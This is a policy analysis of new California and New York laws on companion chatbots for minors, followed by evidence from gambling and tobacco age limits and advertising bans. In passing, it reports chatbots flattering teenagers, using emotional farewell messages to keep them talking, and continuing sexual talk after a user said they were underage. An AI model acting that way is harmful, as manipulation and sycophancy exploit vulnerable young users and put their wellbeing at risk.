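SB 1119 is called Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. It passed the state Senate 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4, according to the California State Senate's *A Victory for Children*. Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026. CalMatters reported that OpenAI supported it.

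Most of the new duties begin on 1 July 2027, according to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026). The act also deletes SB 243's special duties towards known minors, including the break reminder, but it doesn't delay the deletion to the same date. California laws usually take effect on 1 January, so for the first half of 2027 the state may have neither those protections nor most of the new ones. SB 243's crisis protocol and general disclosure rule stay in force throughout.

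To establish a user's age, a company can rely on a signal from the user's device or app store, with a second legal method as a fallback. Another California law requires device and app store suppliers to provide this signal. The company can also give every user the child protections without checking age.

**Default settings.** For users under 18, the chatbot must start with push notifications off and no memory of earlier conversations. A single session can last up to one hour, and total use across the company's companion chatbots can reach two hours a day. Only a parent can change these settings, through an account linked to the child's, so a 17-year-old without a linked parent account can't extend the time limits. Users aged 16 and 17 can reopen saved conversations if the company doesn't use them to build a lasting profile.

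**Prohibited behaviour.** Companies must take "reasonable measures" to prevent 14 kinds of output. These include encouraging self-harm or sexual conversations, but others concern the chatbot's relationship with the child. The chatbot must not express romantic interest in a child, claim to have emotions or a special understanding of the child, encourage the child to rely on it for emotional support, or ask for purchases to keep the relationship going. It also must not discourage breaks, suggest that the child needs to return often, or give "excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context".

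When a threat of self-harm is credible and imminent, the law says the company can either notify a parent whose account is linked, if this would not endanger the child, or give the child a direct route to a crisis helpline. This is less strict than CalMatters reported, which was that companies will have to alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm.

**Advertising and data.** Companies may not target advertisements at children based on personal information from their conversations or on their activity on other sites and apps. They can still show labelled advertisements based on the child's age, rough location or device, or on a product interest the child has expressed in the current session. They may not sell personal information that a child reveals, and may use it only for limited purposes such as safety and providing the service. This limit on use could cover training reward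 models on chat logs. A company would probably argue that such training is part of maintaining the service, and the text does not settle the question.

**Assessments and audits.** Before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot, the company must assess its risks to children and act to reduce them. A company that retrains its model every few weeks may have to repeat the assessment often, though one assessment can cover several comparable chatbots. The first independent audits are due by 1 January 2029, or before release for chatbots launched later. Companies with annual revenue below $500 million are exempt from audits until 2032. An industry group had objected that the bill imposed disproportionate costs on startups, according to a California State Assembly analysis. But the exemption is wide enough that Character.AI, as an independent company, would have qualified even at its peak,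 when its revenue was equivalent to about $64 million a year.

Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and up to $15,000 for an intentional one. Families can sue for actual harm caused by failures in crisis response, default settings or notices, or by prohibited outputs, including unlawful advertising in a chat. They cannot sue over a missing risk assessment or audit.

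### New York's twelve categories

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed S9051B on 28 October 2026. Where California combines limits on use with assessments and audits, New York lists things that a chatbot may not do with a minor. The bill text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), defines an unsafe feature as a design feature that does any of the following at any point in a conversation:

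1. suggests that the chatbot is a real or fictional human character, is alive or has human emotions;
2. states or implies that it has a personal or professional relationship with the user, or is an authority figure;
3. presents replies as the chatbot's own opinions, or makes emotional appeals, whether or not the user asked;
4. engages in flattery or sycophancy;
5. raises the user's emotions unprompted, beyond a direct response to what the user wrote;
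6. uses health or other personal information that the user gave more than twelve hours ago or in any earlier session;
7. deceives minors about the chatbot's mechanical and non-sentient nature;
8. simulates companionship or deceives minors in some other way that the attorney general has identified by regulation;
9. promotes or facilitates suicide, self-harm, disordered eating, or alcohol or drug abuse;
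10. encourages secrecy about the conversations, self-isolation or avoiding help from professionals or suitable adults;
11. optimises engagement in a way that overrides the chatbot's safety guardrails;
12. produces, describes or facilitates sexually explicit conduct or child sexual abuse material.

The law covers almost any chatbot that can hold an open-ended conversation. It exempts systems for a business's internal use, as well as customer service and research tools that can't respond on other topics. The law therefore seems to cover ChatGPT, although no court ruling or regulation has yet settled the question.

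*New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human* (Yanes, 2026) reported that companies must verify users' ages. A company must do so before offering any of the twelve listed features, and it can't simply accept a user's word that he or she is an adult. A company that removed all twelve features for everyone would not need to check. Adults who want a chatbot with a memory or a personality will therefore probably have to prove their age.

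The category banning the use of old personal information has no exception for safety. If a girl mentions suicidal thoughts on Monday, the chatbot apparently can't use that information when she returns on Tuesday, although New York's 2025 law still requires a crisis protocol. California lets chatbots remember what is necessary for a child's safety. The eleventh category leaves most engagement optimisation legal. A company can still choose the reply most likely to keep a teenager talking, if that reply breaks no safety guardrail and falls into none of the other categories.

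Whether the laws cover the farewell messages that De Freitas and colleagues studied depends on the wording. A companion that claims to be hurt when a child leaves would fall under both states' bans on claiming emotions. "You're leaving already?" probably discourages breaks, which California prohibits. But the tactic that kept people talking longest, a hint that there is one more thing to say, contains no flattery, no claim of feeling and no open request to stay. A California court might still decide that it discourages breaks. Nothing on New York's list clearly covers it, though the attorney general could add a category that does.

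Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. A court can also order a company to destroy unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it. Under the bill text, the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) notes that a news report gave 1 June instead, and that a memo accompanying the governor's approval might change the date.

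If New York starts in January, teenagers there will have protections for six months that teenagers in California lack. Researchers could use those six months as a natural experiment, unless companies change their chatbots nationwide.

### The provisions by tool

| Tool | SB 243 (California) | SB 1119 (California) | S9051B (New York) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | Extra duties if the company knows the user is a minor | Age signal from device or app store, or child protections for all | Age check before a user gets any listed feature |
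| Advertising | None | No targeting based on chats or activity elsewhere; labels on advertisements | None |
| Warnings | AI disclosure, unsuitability notice, three-hourly break reminders | Repeated AI notices, usage reminders, published safety policy | None in this law; the 2025 law requires three-hourly AI reminders |
| Time and money | None beyond reminders | One hour per session and two per day by default; measures against appeals to spend for the relationship's sake | None |
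| Design | Suicide protocol; measures against sexual content | Risk assessment; notifications and memory off; measures against 14 kinds of output | Twelve prohibited categories |
| Enforcement | Private suits for at least $1,000 per violation; annual reports | Prosecutors, private suits over harm, audits, public complaints | Attorney general only; up to $25,000 per violation |

None of these laws caps how much a young person can spend. That is a notable omission given the history of gambling and loot boxes, though it matters less for apps that charge a flat subscription.

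### Federal and foreign rules

The main federal proposal on minors and AI companions is the GUARD Act, which senators introduced in October 2025. It would ban AI companions for minors and require chatbots to disclose that they are AI. Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, still described Congress as doing little to regulate AI.

Australia regulates companion chatbots through industry codes, which its online safety regulator registered in September 2025. Since March 2026, the codes have required services to keep sexual content and material promoting self-harm away from minors, with age checks where the risk is high. The codes focus more on harmful content than on emotional attachment, so a service might comply even if its chatbot uses emotional appeals to keep a child talking.

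The European Union's AI Act has banned some manipulative AI since February 2025, including systems that exploit vulnerabilities related to age. But the ban applies only if a system materially distorts someone's behaviour and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A chatbot that keeps a teenager up for an extra twenty minutes may not meet that threshold. The European Commission has consulted on a Digital Fairness Act, which could address addictive design more directly.

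In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules that forbade companies from making emotional dependence or the replacement of social contact a design goal. The rules also required an easy way to leave companion conversations, a reminder after two hours of continuous use, and a guardian's consent before a minor could use an emotional companion. The rule on design goals applies to how companies train their models, which the American laws mostly don't regulate, but an inspector would need a company's internal records to enforce it.

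### Vague categories

American constitutional law requires a statute to give people fair notice of what it prohibits. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told Levy that New York's law leaves unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". If a child asks whether a short story is any good, the reply may look like both an opinion and praise. A history lesson in which the chatbot speaks as Abraham Lincoln seems to involve a fictional or real human character. CCIA's *Veto Request on NY S 9051 A 10379* (2026), from a technology trade association, warned that the bill would effectively eliminate personalised tutoring and push minors towards unregulated foreign apps. The Business Council's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, written on behalf of New York employers, also predicted an effective ban for minors.

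Both groups were commenting on earlier drafts, but the final version is no narrower on flattery. The draft that CCIA quoted covered only flattery that took priority over the user's safety. The enacted ban has no such limit, and it does not restrict the duty to "reasonable measures" as California's law does. Suppose a chatbot sends New York teenagers a million replies a day, and one in 10,000 is flattering. If each of those 100 replies counted as a violation, the maximum penalty would be $2.5 million a day. The company could argue that a stray reply is not a "design feature", and the law doesn't specify how to count violations.

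The best reply to the charge of vagueness is that the attorney general can issue regulations with definitions and examples. That office also helped write the bill, according to Common Sense Media's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026). Legislators could hardly list every manipulative sentence in advance, and companies could easily train chatbots around a precise list. Still, companies have had about two months between the signing and the January start date. Until they know what counts as flattery, their cheapest response may be to exclude minors, as Newsom feared they would under AB 1064. Measuring flattery in a trained chatbot is a separate problem.

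### Free speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to restrict speech because of its content. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the US Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling violent video games to minors. It held that games were protected speech and that the state's studies showed a correlation with aggression but did not prove that games caused it. The evidence on teenagers and companion chatbots has a similar weakness. If courts apply the same test, laws that ban chatbots from giving opinions, flattering users or expressing emotion will be hard to defend.

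Defenders of the laws answer that a chatbot's output is the behaviour of a product, with no human speaker expressing anything through it. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit against Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that the output of the company's chatbots was speech. That ruling does not bind other courts, and it leaves open whether users have a right to receive the output regardless of who or what produced it.

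Age checks are also disputed because they burden adults as well as children. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld age verification for pornographic websites, but it relied on the states' established power to keep sexual material from children, and most companion conversations are not sexual. The legally safest provisions are probably those that don't depend on what the chatbot says, such as California's time limits and its requirement that notifications be off by default. Both states' laws allow a court to strike down one part and leave the rest in force.

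### Federal pre-emption

A valid federal law overrides a state law that conflicts with it. Technology companies often favour a single national standard, because otherwise they may need different chatbots for different states. President Donald Trump has warned states not to regulate AI, and in December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge their AI laws in court. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, so the government would have to persuade a court that the state law conflicts with the Constitution or existing federal law, or persuade Congress to pass a new federal law overriding it.

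Child safety laws are among the least likely to fall this way. In his order, Trump asked for a legislative proposal that would pre-empt state AI laws but spare those protecting children. In July 2025 the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Companies might also invoke Section 230, the federal law that shields websites from liability for what other people post. This defence is weak for a companion chatbot, because the company's own model generates the replies, but it is stronger for catalogue apps where another user has written the character.

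## Age limits and age checks

New York and California now require companies to treat young users differently from adults, so their laws depend on companies being able to tell who is young. Shops and gambling operators have had to identify young customers for decades, with very uneven results. Finnish teenagers gambled far less after Finland raised its gambling age, but smoking among American teenagers barely changed after the United States raised its tobacco age.

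### Finland's gambling age

Until 2010, Finns could gamble from age 15, and slot machines stood in supermarkets, kiosks, petrol stations and cafés. Finland raised the limit to 18 for most gambling in October 2010 and for slot machines in July 2011. From then on, children could not use the machines even with an adult beside them, according to the Ministry of Social Affairs and Health's *Only adults can play slot machines*.

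*Gambling Among Finnish 14–16-Year-Old Adolescents* (Latvala, Lintonen and colleagues, 2021) compared five rounds of a national school survey, each with at least 50,000 pupils. The table gives the share of pupils who gambled at least weekly.

| | 2008–2009 | 2010–2011 | 2013 | 2015 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boys | 38.7% | 36.3% | 11.4% | 13.2% | 13.1% |
| Girls | 5.2% | 5.0% | 1.2% | 1.3% | 1.4% |

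Among boys, weekly gambling fell by 25 percentage points between 2010–2011 and 2013, a relative drop of 69%. The survey's organisers changed the answer options after 2009, which complicates comparisons with the first round. But the 2010–2011 and 2013 rounds used the same options, so the new wording can't explain the fall between them.

The lack of a comparison country is a more serious problem, because youth gambling was also declining in places that had not changed their age limits. In England and Wales, the share of 11- to 15-year-olds who had gambled in the past week fell from 22% in 2007 to 16% in 2016 (figures cited in Raisamo, Kinnunen and colleagues, 2019, *Adolescent Gambling, Gambling Expenditure and Gambling–Related Harms in Finland, 2011–2017*). That is a relative fall of 27% in nine years, compared with 69% in about two years in Finland. The surveys differ, but a background trend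 of that size would explain only a small part of the Finnish drop.

Raisamo and colleagues also had a comparison group inside Finland, because their survey included 18-year-olds, who could still gamble legally. Between 2011 and 2017, the share who had gambled in the past six months fell from 42% to 15% among 12- to 16-year-olds, but only from 52% to 50% among 18-year-olds. Among the younger gamblers, the share reporting problems such as guilt, debts or conflicts with parents also fell, from 13.5% to 7.4%. Because far fewer 12- to 16-year-olds gambled, the share of the whole age group reporting harm fell from roughly 6% to 1%.

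This is unusually good outcome evidence for an age limit, though fewer than four in ten boys answered the survey. *A Perspective on Age Restrictions and Other Harm Reduction Approaches* (Shi, Colder Carras and colleagues, 2021) also cites a Finnish study in which slot machine and lottery gambling fell among 18- and 19-year-olds too. Either the ban also affected slightly older friends, or something else was reducing gambling at the same time.

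Poorer families benefited less. Between 2008–2009 and 2017, weekly gambling fell by 69% among boys with highly educated, employed parents, but by only 29% among boys whose parents had little education and were out of work. Latvala and colleagues suggest that educated parents may supervise gambling more closely.

Parental supervision might also explain how the limit worked, because shop staff did very little to enforce it. *Compliance with the legal age limits for alcohol, tobacco and gambling* (2016) reports that staff stopped only 4% of 170 test attempts to play slot machines in two Finnish towns. The machines did not require identification until 2021, according to *Self-exclusion from gambling*. Most of the fall therefore happened without effective age checks. The law may have worked mainly by changing what parents allowed and what teenagers thought they could get away with.

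It is hard to tell how much the identification requirement contributed to the decline in youth gambling, because gambling was already falling and the pandemic had also closed the machines for a time. *Risk and Protective Factors for Gambling Among Youth by origin* (Raitasalo, Järvinen-Tassopoulos and colleagues, 2024) reports that weekly gambling among 14- to 16-year-olds fell from 6.7% in 2017 to 4.4% in 2019 and 3.9% in 2021. In 2024, 9.8% of Finnish 15- and 16-year-olds had gambled on-site in the past year, about half the European average of 19.4% (Castrén, Järvinen-Tassopoulos and Raitasalo, 2026, *Gender Differences in On-Site and Online Gambling Among Finnish Adolescents*).

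### Tobacco sales laws

In the 1990s, three Massachusetts communities enforced the ban on selling tobacco to minors, while three similar communities did not. At the start, 68% of shops sold to underage test buyers. Two years later, 82% of shops in the enforcing communities obeyed the law, compared with 45% in the others. Yet teenagers found it only slightly harder to buy cigarettes, and they smoked as much as before.

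This may be because teenagers can try more than one shop. If each shop has an 82% chance of refusing, a teenager who tries five has a 63% chance (1 − 0.82⁵) of finding one that sells. Local teenagers soon learn which shop that is, and one successful buyer can supply a group of friends.

*Youth access interventions do not affect youth smoking* (Fichtenberg and Glantz, 2002) combined five controlled studies of programmes to stop shops selling tobacco to minors. Youth smoking was 1.5 percentage points lower with a programme than without one, but the confidence interval ran from 6.0 points lower to 2.9 points higher. Fichtenberg and Glantz found no relationship between how well shops complied and how many teenagers smoked, and recommended spending the money on other measures.

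Supporters of enforcement reply that the Massachusetts programme never cut off the supply, since teenagers there kept buying cigarettes. They point to 19 programmes that did disrupt sales, all followed by less youth smoking. In a randomised trial in Minnesota, for instance, enforcement reduced daily smoking by 28% relative to comparison communities. The distinction is reasonable, but it sorts programmes partly by their results. If teenagers lose interest in cigarettes, they will buy fewer whatever the shops do, and the programme will appear to have disrupted sales.

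A national study avoids that problem by measuring what shops did. *Enforcement of underage sales laws as a predictor of daily smoking* (DiFranza, Savageau and Fletcher, 2009) found that each additional percentage point of shop compliance in a state was associated with 2% lower odds of daily smoking among teenagers, so a ten-point difference would correspond to about 18% lower odds. The researchers adjusted for cigarette prices, media campaigns and restaurant smoking rules, but states that enforce sales laws strictly may also discourage smoking in ways that the study did not measure.

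Many American cities and states later raised the minimum age for buying tobacco from 18 to 21, and Congress did so nationally in December 2019. *Expanding the evidence base* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2026) pooled four studies of these laws, known as Tobacco 21, that compared places with and without one, before and after it began. The pooled estimate was a fall of one percentage point in smoking among people aged 11 to 20, but it was not statistically significant (the confidence interval ran from a 3-point fall to a 0.3-point rise). One point could still matter where few young people smoke, since a fall from 5% to 4% would mean a fifth fewer smokers.

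Li and colleagues also estimated how much the true effect would vary from place to place. Their prediction interval ran from a 5-point fall to a 2-point rise. The design of the law may explain some of this variation. Li and colleagues cite an evaluation that found no overall effect of state laws on smoking, but found less smoking where states licensed retailers, set penalties for violations and let local governments adopt stricter rules.

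The effect also seems to depend on age. Davies, Bogdanovica and colleagues (2024) reviewed 23 studies in *What is the Relationship Between Raising the Minimum Legal Sales Age*. They judged the evidence that Tobacco 21 reduces smoking to be moderate for ages 18 to 20 but low for ages 11 to 17. Shops were already banned from selling to the younger group, so the new laws could affect that group only indirectly, mainly by making it harder for slightly older friends to buy tobacco.

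Shops were also slow to comply with the federal law. *A Rapid Evaluation of the US Federal Tobacco 21 (T21) Law* (Agaku, Nkosi and colleagues, 2022) found that only 17% of school students who tried to buy cigarettes in 2020 said they were refused because of their age. Fewer students than in 2019 thought it was easy to buy tobacco in a shop, but about 86% still thought it was easy to buy online.

### Why gambling fell more than smoking

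Finland also raised its minimum age for buying tobacco, from 16 to 18 in 1995, which helps test whether the product matters. The Institute of Medicine's *Public Health Implications of Raising the Minimum Age of Legal Access* (2015) describes a study that found no immediate effect on teenagers' smoking. Smoking fell among 14- and 16-year-olds only after 2000, when the government began requiring retailers to have a plan for preventing underage sales. Teenagers bought less tobacco from shops but got more from friends, relatives and strangers. By 1999, 18-year-olds were also buying tobacco for friends more often than in the 1970s.

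A teenager can smoke a cigarette that someone else bought, and do it out of sight, but to play a slot machine he has to go to a shop each time, where a neighbour or parent may see him. This probably explains much of the difference, though no study has tested it directly. The 4% refusal rate suggests that being seen by staff mattered less than being seen by people who knew the player.

When Britain raised its tobacco age from 16 to 18 in 2007, smoking in England and Wales fell about three times as much among 16- and 17-year-olds as among adults, according to the Institute of Medicine. Addiction also affects how well an age limit works. *Beyond Tobacco Prevention* cites evidence that Tobacco 21 reduced smoking at ages 18 to 20 without leading more smokers to quit, so the laws seem to work mainly by preventing people from starting. An age limit might likewise do more for a 12-year-old who has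 never used a companion chatbot than for a 16-year-old who has talked to the same character for a year.

An adult can pass a chatbot account to a teenager, as with a cigarette but not a slot machine. An older brother, for example, can set up an account in his own name and share the password. Unlike a packet of cigarettes, the account doesn't run out, and the teenager can use it alone in a bedroom, where nobody sees the screen. If one app blocks the teenager, there are hundreds of others, and someone with a suitable computer can run a language model without any account.

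But a chatbot company has an advantage over a tobacco company because it handles every message. If someone using a 30-year-old's account starts asking about Year 9 homework, the company can notice and check the user's age again. Teenagers may also be less willing to share an account than a cigarette, since anyone with the password can read what they have told their companion. A company that checks age only at sign-up doesn't use what it can learn from later messages, but repeated checks reduce users' privacy.

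### How age checks work, and how often they fail

The simplest age check is to ask for a date of birth, but any child can make one up. Shi and colleagues report a similar problem in gambling shops, where sellers complied with the age limit in none of the tests when they only asked customers their age, compared with 67% when they asked for identification. More rigorous methods of age assurance use documents, faces, behaviour or information from the user's device.

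In a document check, the user photographs a passport or driving licence and usually takes a selfie. Software checks the document for signs of forgery and compares its photo with the selfie. The check gives an exact age if the document is genuine and belongs to the user, but many teenagers and some adults have no suitable document.

Face estimation needs only a selfie. A model trained on photographs of people of known age predicts the user's age, and the company compares the result with a threshold. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested six such programs in 2024. On a set of visa photographs, the best was off by an average of 3.1 years, compared with 4.3 years for the best program in 2014. Newer programs are probably more accurate.

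Suppose the errors follow a bell curve, with an average error of 3.1 years in either direction. The table shows how often a program would treat people as adults if the company set the threshold at 18, or at 25 to leave a safety margin.

| True age | Treated as an adult, threshold 18 | Treated as an adult, threshold 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 22% | 0.5% |
| 17 | 40% | 2% |
| 21 | 78% | 15% |
| 30 | 99.9% | 90% |

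The higher threshold stops nearly all minors but also sends 85% of 21-year-olds to another check, usually of a document. Real errors vary with age, lighting and the person's appearance, so these figures only illustrate the trade-off. The difficulty is greatest for people close to 18, including many of the teenagers who use companion apps.

Behavioural prediction uses a model to estimate whether someone is a minor from signs such as how long the account has existed, when the person uses it and what they talk about. OpenAI automatically moves accounts that its system identifies as under 18 to its version of ChatGPT for teenagers, according to Koh (2026), in *mandate age checks on ai chatbots to protect minors*. Most users don't have to do anything, but the model needs some account history, so a minor with a new account may go undetected for a while. Outsiders also find the method hard to test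 because they can't easily create thousands of realistic accounts with known ages.

An age signal comes from the phone or app store. A parent enters a child's birth date when setting up the device, and apps then receive an age band, such as 13 to 15, without seeing a document. California's new law lets companies rely on these signals. They are inexpensive and reveal little about the user, but they describe the person the device was set up for, so a child using a parent's old phone may be classed as an adult.

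Whatever the method, the number of mistakes depends on how many users are minors. Call it a false positive when the system classes an adult as a minor, and a false negative when it classes a minor as an adult. State attorneys general count about one minor's account in every ten on Character.AI in the United States. Take 1,000 such users, and suppose that a system correctly identifies 90% of minors and wrongly flags 5% of adults:

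- Of the 100 minors, it flags 90 and misses 10.
- Of the 900 adults, it flags 45 and lets 855 through.
- Of the 135 people flagged, 45 are adults, or one in three.

So a system with seemingly low error rates can still be wrong about a third of the people it restricts. Whether that is tolerable depends on how it restricts them. If the system moves an adult to a teenagers' version, she can prove her age and switch back. Being locked out of the app until she uploads a passport is a much greater burden.

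The company also has to act on what it learns. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), which analyses accounts of teenagers' overreliance on companion chatbots, describes a user who told a chatbot during role-play that they were underage, but the chatbot continued to use sexual language. An age check at sign-up would not have prevented this unless the company also changed how the chatbot treats minors.

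### After Character.AI closed its chats to minors

Character.AI announced on 29 October 2025 that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would limit these chats to two hours a day until then and gradually lower the limit. Minors could keep their accounts and make videos, stories and streams with characters. The company also introduced a new age-assurance system. Child safety advocates welcomed the decision, but Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported questions about how the company would verify ages.

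Those doubts seem to have been reasonable. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), a study of young people's use of Character.AI, describes the age restrictions as weakly enforced and easy to evade with a false age. Its evidence that young people still get past them is anecdotal, drawn partly from conversations they share on TikTok. The attorneys general count 2.1 million minors' accounts, but this doesn't prove that the restriction failed, because minors could keep accounts without open-ended chat.

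Nobody has published data on what the affected teenagers did after Character.AI's restriction. Some will have lied about their age, some will have moved to another app or to ChatGPT, and others will have stopped. The Pew survey in which 9% of American teenagers used Character.AI took place just before the restriction. Repeating it with the same questions could show how far use of the app fell and whether use of other chatbots rose, but finding out what individual teenagers did would require following the same people over time.

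In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, some users supported age limits and measures against sexual content but objected to losing everything at once. Those who had relied on a companion to cope with difficult periods said they had lost a source of support, and asked for alternatives and time to adjust. Character.AI gave them less than four weeks. Researchers quoted in Child Mags' *How do teens really use AI companions?* add that the restriction also ended playful and creative uses. People who post about losing a companion are probably more attached than most, so we can't tell from these accounts how common such distress was.

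Finland's experience offers mild reassurance that a higher age limit won't push teenagers to gamble online instead. Shi and colleagues report that after the limit rose, online gambling increased in other age groups but not among 15- to 17-year-olds, only about 4% of whom gambled online. They suggest that teenagers had trouble getting the credit cards they needed. Most chatbots are free to start, so a teenager who wants a different one faces no such obstacle. Castrén and colleagues report that by 2024, many of the Finnish teenagers who gambled online were using foreign sites.

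When governments restrict a product, they can also tighten the rules on likely substitutes. When Finland closed its slot machines during the pandemic, the authorities temporarily lowered the limits on fast online games because they feared that gamblers would move online (*Availability restrictions and mandatory precommitment in land-based gambling*). For chatbots, this would mean covering general assistants as well as companion apps. China banned emotional AI relationships for minors in July 2026 (Mehrotra, 2026, *Falling in love with a chatbot is now off limits for kids*), a broader approach than any single company could take.

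### Australia's social media age limit

Since 10 December 2025, Australia has required large social media platforms, including Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube, to keep under-16s from holding accounts. A month later, the country's online safety regulator, eSafety, announced that platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts. This shows that platforms can act on a large scale when they face heavy fines, but not how many children stopped using social media, because a child may have had several accounts or opened a new one with a false age.

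The regulator also reported that downloads of alternative apps jumped when the limit began, but that use of them did not rise in the same way. One month is too short to rule out a later move to these apps, since teenagers may need time to agree on where to go. They could switch between companion chatbots more easily than between social networks, because a chatbot works just as well when none of their friends use it. The age limit does not cover stand-alone chatbots, so some children who lost their social media accounts may have spent more time with one.

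### Privacy and access

Companies are investing heavily in age checks. ABC News' *Social media companies are trying harder to know which users are kids* (2026) reports that Meta, Google, TikTok and Roblox are expanding their checks as public opinion and regulators turn against the companies. Koh argues that governments should make age checks compulsory for chatbots, because protections for teenagers do little if a company doesn't know which users are teenagers.

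The main objection to age checks is privacy. People tell companion chatbots about their sex lives, illnesses and worst thoughts, and a document check can tie this to their legal names. In October 2025, the chat platform Discord disclosed that attackers might have obtained about 70,000 users' identity photographs through a contractor. Whether a company keeps its promises about data may also depend on who owns it. According to Brinsa's *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid*, one bidder in Character.AI's bankruptcy offered $10 million for a package that included users' chat histories, on the condition that they be transferred without asking users again.

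Better design can reduce this risk considerably. An independent checker can examine the document, tell the chatbot company only that the user is over 18, and delete the image. The checker doesn't need to know which app the person wants to use. Users still have to trust the checker to delete the images, so regulators would need to audit this. Device signals reveal even less about the user. Behavioural prediction avoids documents for most people, but it analyses their conversations, which some may find more intrusive than showing a passport.

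The other objection is that adults without documents may lose access to a legal product, and a teenager who can't talk to his parents may lose the only place where he discusses a problem. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, written for a technology policy think tank, Ambrose (2026) argues that age verification and blanket bans have already proved ineffective on social media. She prefers transparency, targeted safeguards and better parental controls.

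A company can use an age check to give minors a chatbot with stronger protections instead of banning them. Minors then have less reason to lie about their age or go elsewhere, and it is easier to correct the mistake when an adult is classified as a minor. Parental controls are a weaker substitute, because they work best in families where parents have the time and knowledge to use them. Finland's gambling age limit seems to have relied heavily on parents. In 2017, the odds of weekly gambling there were about four times as high for boys from the least advantaged families as for boys from the most advantaged, up from 1.7 times before the law.

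## Restrictions on advertising and promotion

Advertising bans are meant to reduce the number of teenagers who want a product, while age limits stop some of those who want it from getting it. Governments have restricted tobacco advertising since the 1960s, and several European countries have tightened their rules on gambling advertising since 2018. The results vary widely, partly because some bans leave more advertising in place than others.

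### How advertising recruits, and where the money goes

Tobacco companies long argued that advertising only moves smokers from one brand to another, in which case a ban would hardly affect the number of smokers. Public health researchers reply that advertising makes smoking look more common and more accepted than it is. *Youth Smoking Prevalence in Developed and Developing Countries* (Nelson, 2003) cites an experiment in which non-smoking American seventh-graders who saw cigarette advertisements then thought better of classmates who smoked. Advertising that works this way can influence children without persuading them that smoking is safe.

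A company barred from one kind of advertising can spend the money on other kinds. Saffer (2003), in *The Effect of Advertising on Tobacco and Alcohol Consumption*, explains that advertising has diminishing returns, so the first million spent on a channel wins more customers than the tenth. Money moved to the remaining channels therefore wins fewer customers than it did before the ban, but still wins some.

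Suppose a company splits its advertising budget evenly across ten channels, and the number of customers each channel brings in rises with the square root of the money spent on it. If the government closes one channel and the company divides the same budget among the other nine, it loses only about 5% of its new customers, because √(9/10) is about 0.95. It could make up the loss by raising its budget by 11%. Closing five channels would cut recruitment by 29%, and closing nine would cut it by 68%. Real channels are not equally useful, but wherever returns diminish like this, the first closures reduce recruitment much less than the last ones.

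Tobacco companies have several times responded to limits on one form of advertising by moving their money to others. They gave up American billboards in a 1998 legal settlement with the states. Evidence presented to the US government's Interagency Committee on Smoking and Health indicated that they then spent more on promotion in shops, and that magazine advertising for cigarettes increased, particularly in magazines with many young readers. After Mexico restricted outdoor advertising in 2008, companies turned to shops, direct promotions and sponsored events, according to Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Comprehensive Bans on Tobacco Advertising, Promotion, and Sponsorship Effectively Decrease Tobacco Use* (2026).

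### Did tobacco bans reduce smoking?

*Tobacco Advertising* (Saffer and Chaloupka, 1999) compared 22 wealthy countries over about 20 years, using a form of difference-in-differences and adjusting for cigarette prices, income and unemployment. A comprehensive set of advertising bans reduced tobacco consumption by 6.3%, while a limited set, which left companies other ways to promote cigarettes, had little or no effect.

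The estimated effects tended to shrink after those adjustments, which suggests that countries with strict advertising bans were also discouraging smoking in other ways. Saffer's later study of 102 countries could not adjust for price or income. It found that consumption fell by 8% with comprehensive bans and 1% with partial ones, but higher tobacco taxes may account for some of that difference. Both studies measured total tobacco consumption, so they don't show how many teenagers never started.

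*Effectiveness of tobacco advertising, promotion and sponsorship bans on smoking prevalence* (Saad, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) pooled 16 studies with about half a million participants and looked at starting and quitting smoking separately.

| Outcome | Measure | Pooled estimate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking now | Odds ratio | 0.80 | 0.68 to 0.95 |
| Starting to smoke | Hazard ratio | 0.63 | 0.48 to 0.82 |
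| Quitting | Odds ratio | 1.10 | 0.86 to 1.40 |

A hazard ratio compares how quickly something happens in two groups. Here, people under a ban took up smoking at a rate 37% lower than others. Their odds of being a smoker were 20% lower. If 20% of people would have smoked without a ban, that reduction in odds would bring the share down to about 16.7%. The result for quitting is compatible with a modest harm, no effect or a substantial benefit. Only three studies measured quitting, and many of their participants dropped out.

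These estimates are probably too favourable. According to BMJ Group, whose journal published the analysis, most of the studies had a moderate risk of bias and three had a high risk. Most also had no direct comparison group, so some of the decline attributed to bans may already have been under way. The reduction in smoking was larger in studies that lasted five to ten years than in shorter ones. Bans may take time to work, but longer studies also include more of any decline that would have happened anyway.

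Most of the bans that Saad and colleagues examined were partial, although the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids cites their result as evidence for comprehensive bans. Taken at face value, the result contradicts Saffer and Chaloupka, who found almost no benefit from limited bans.

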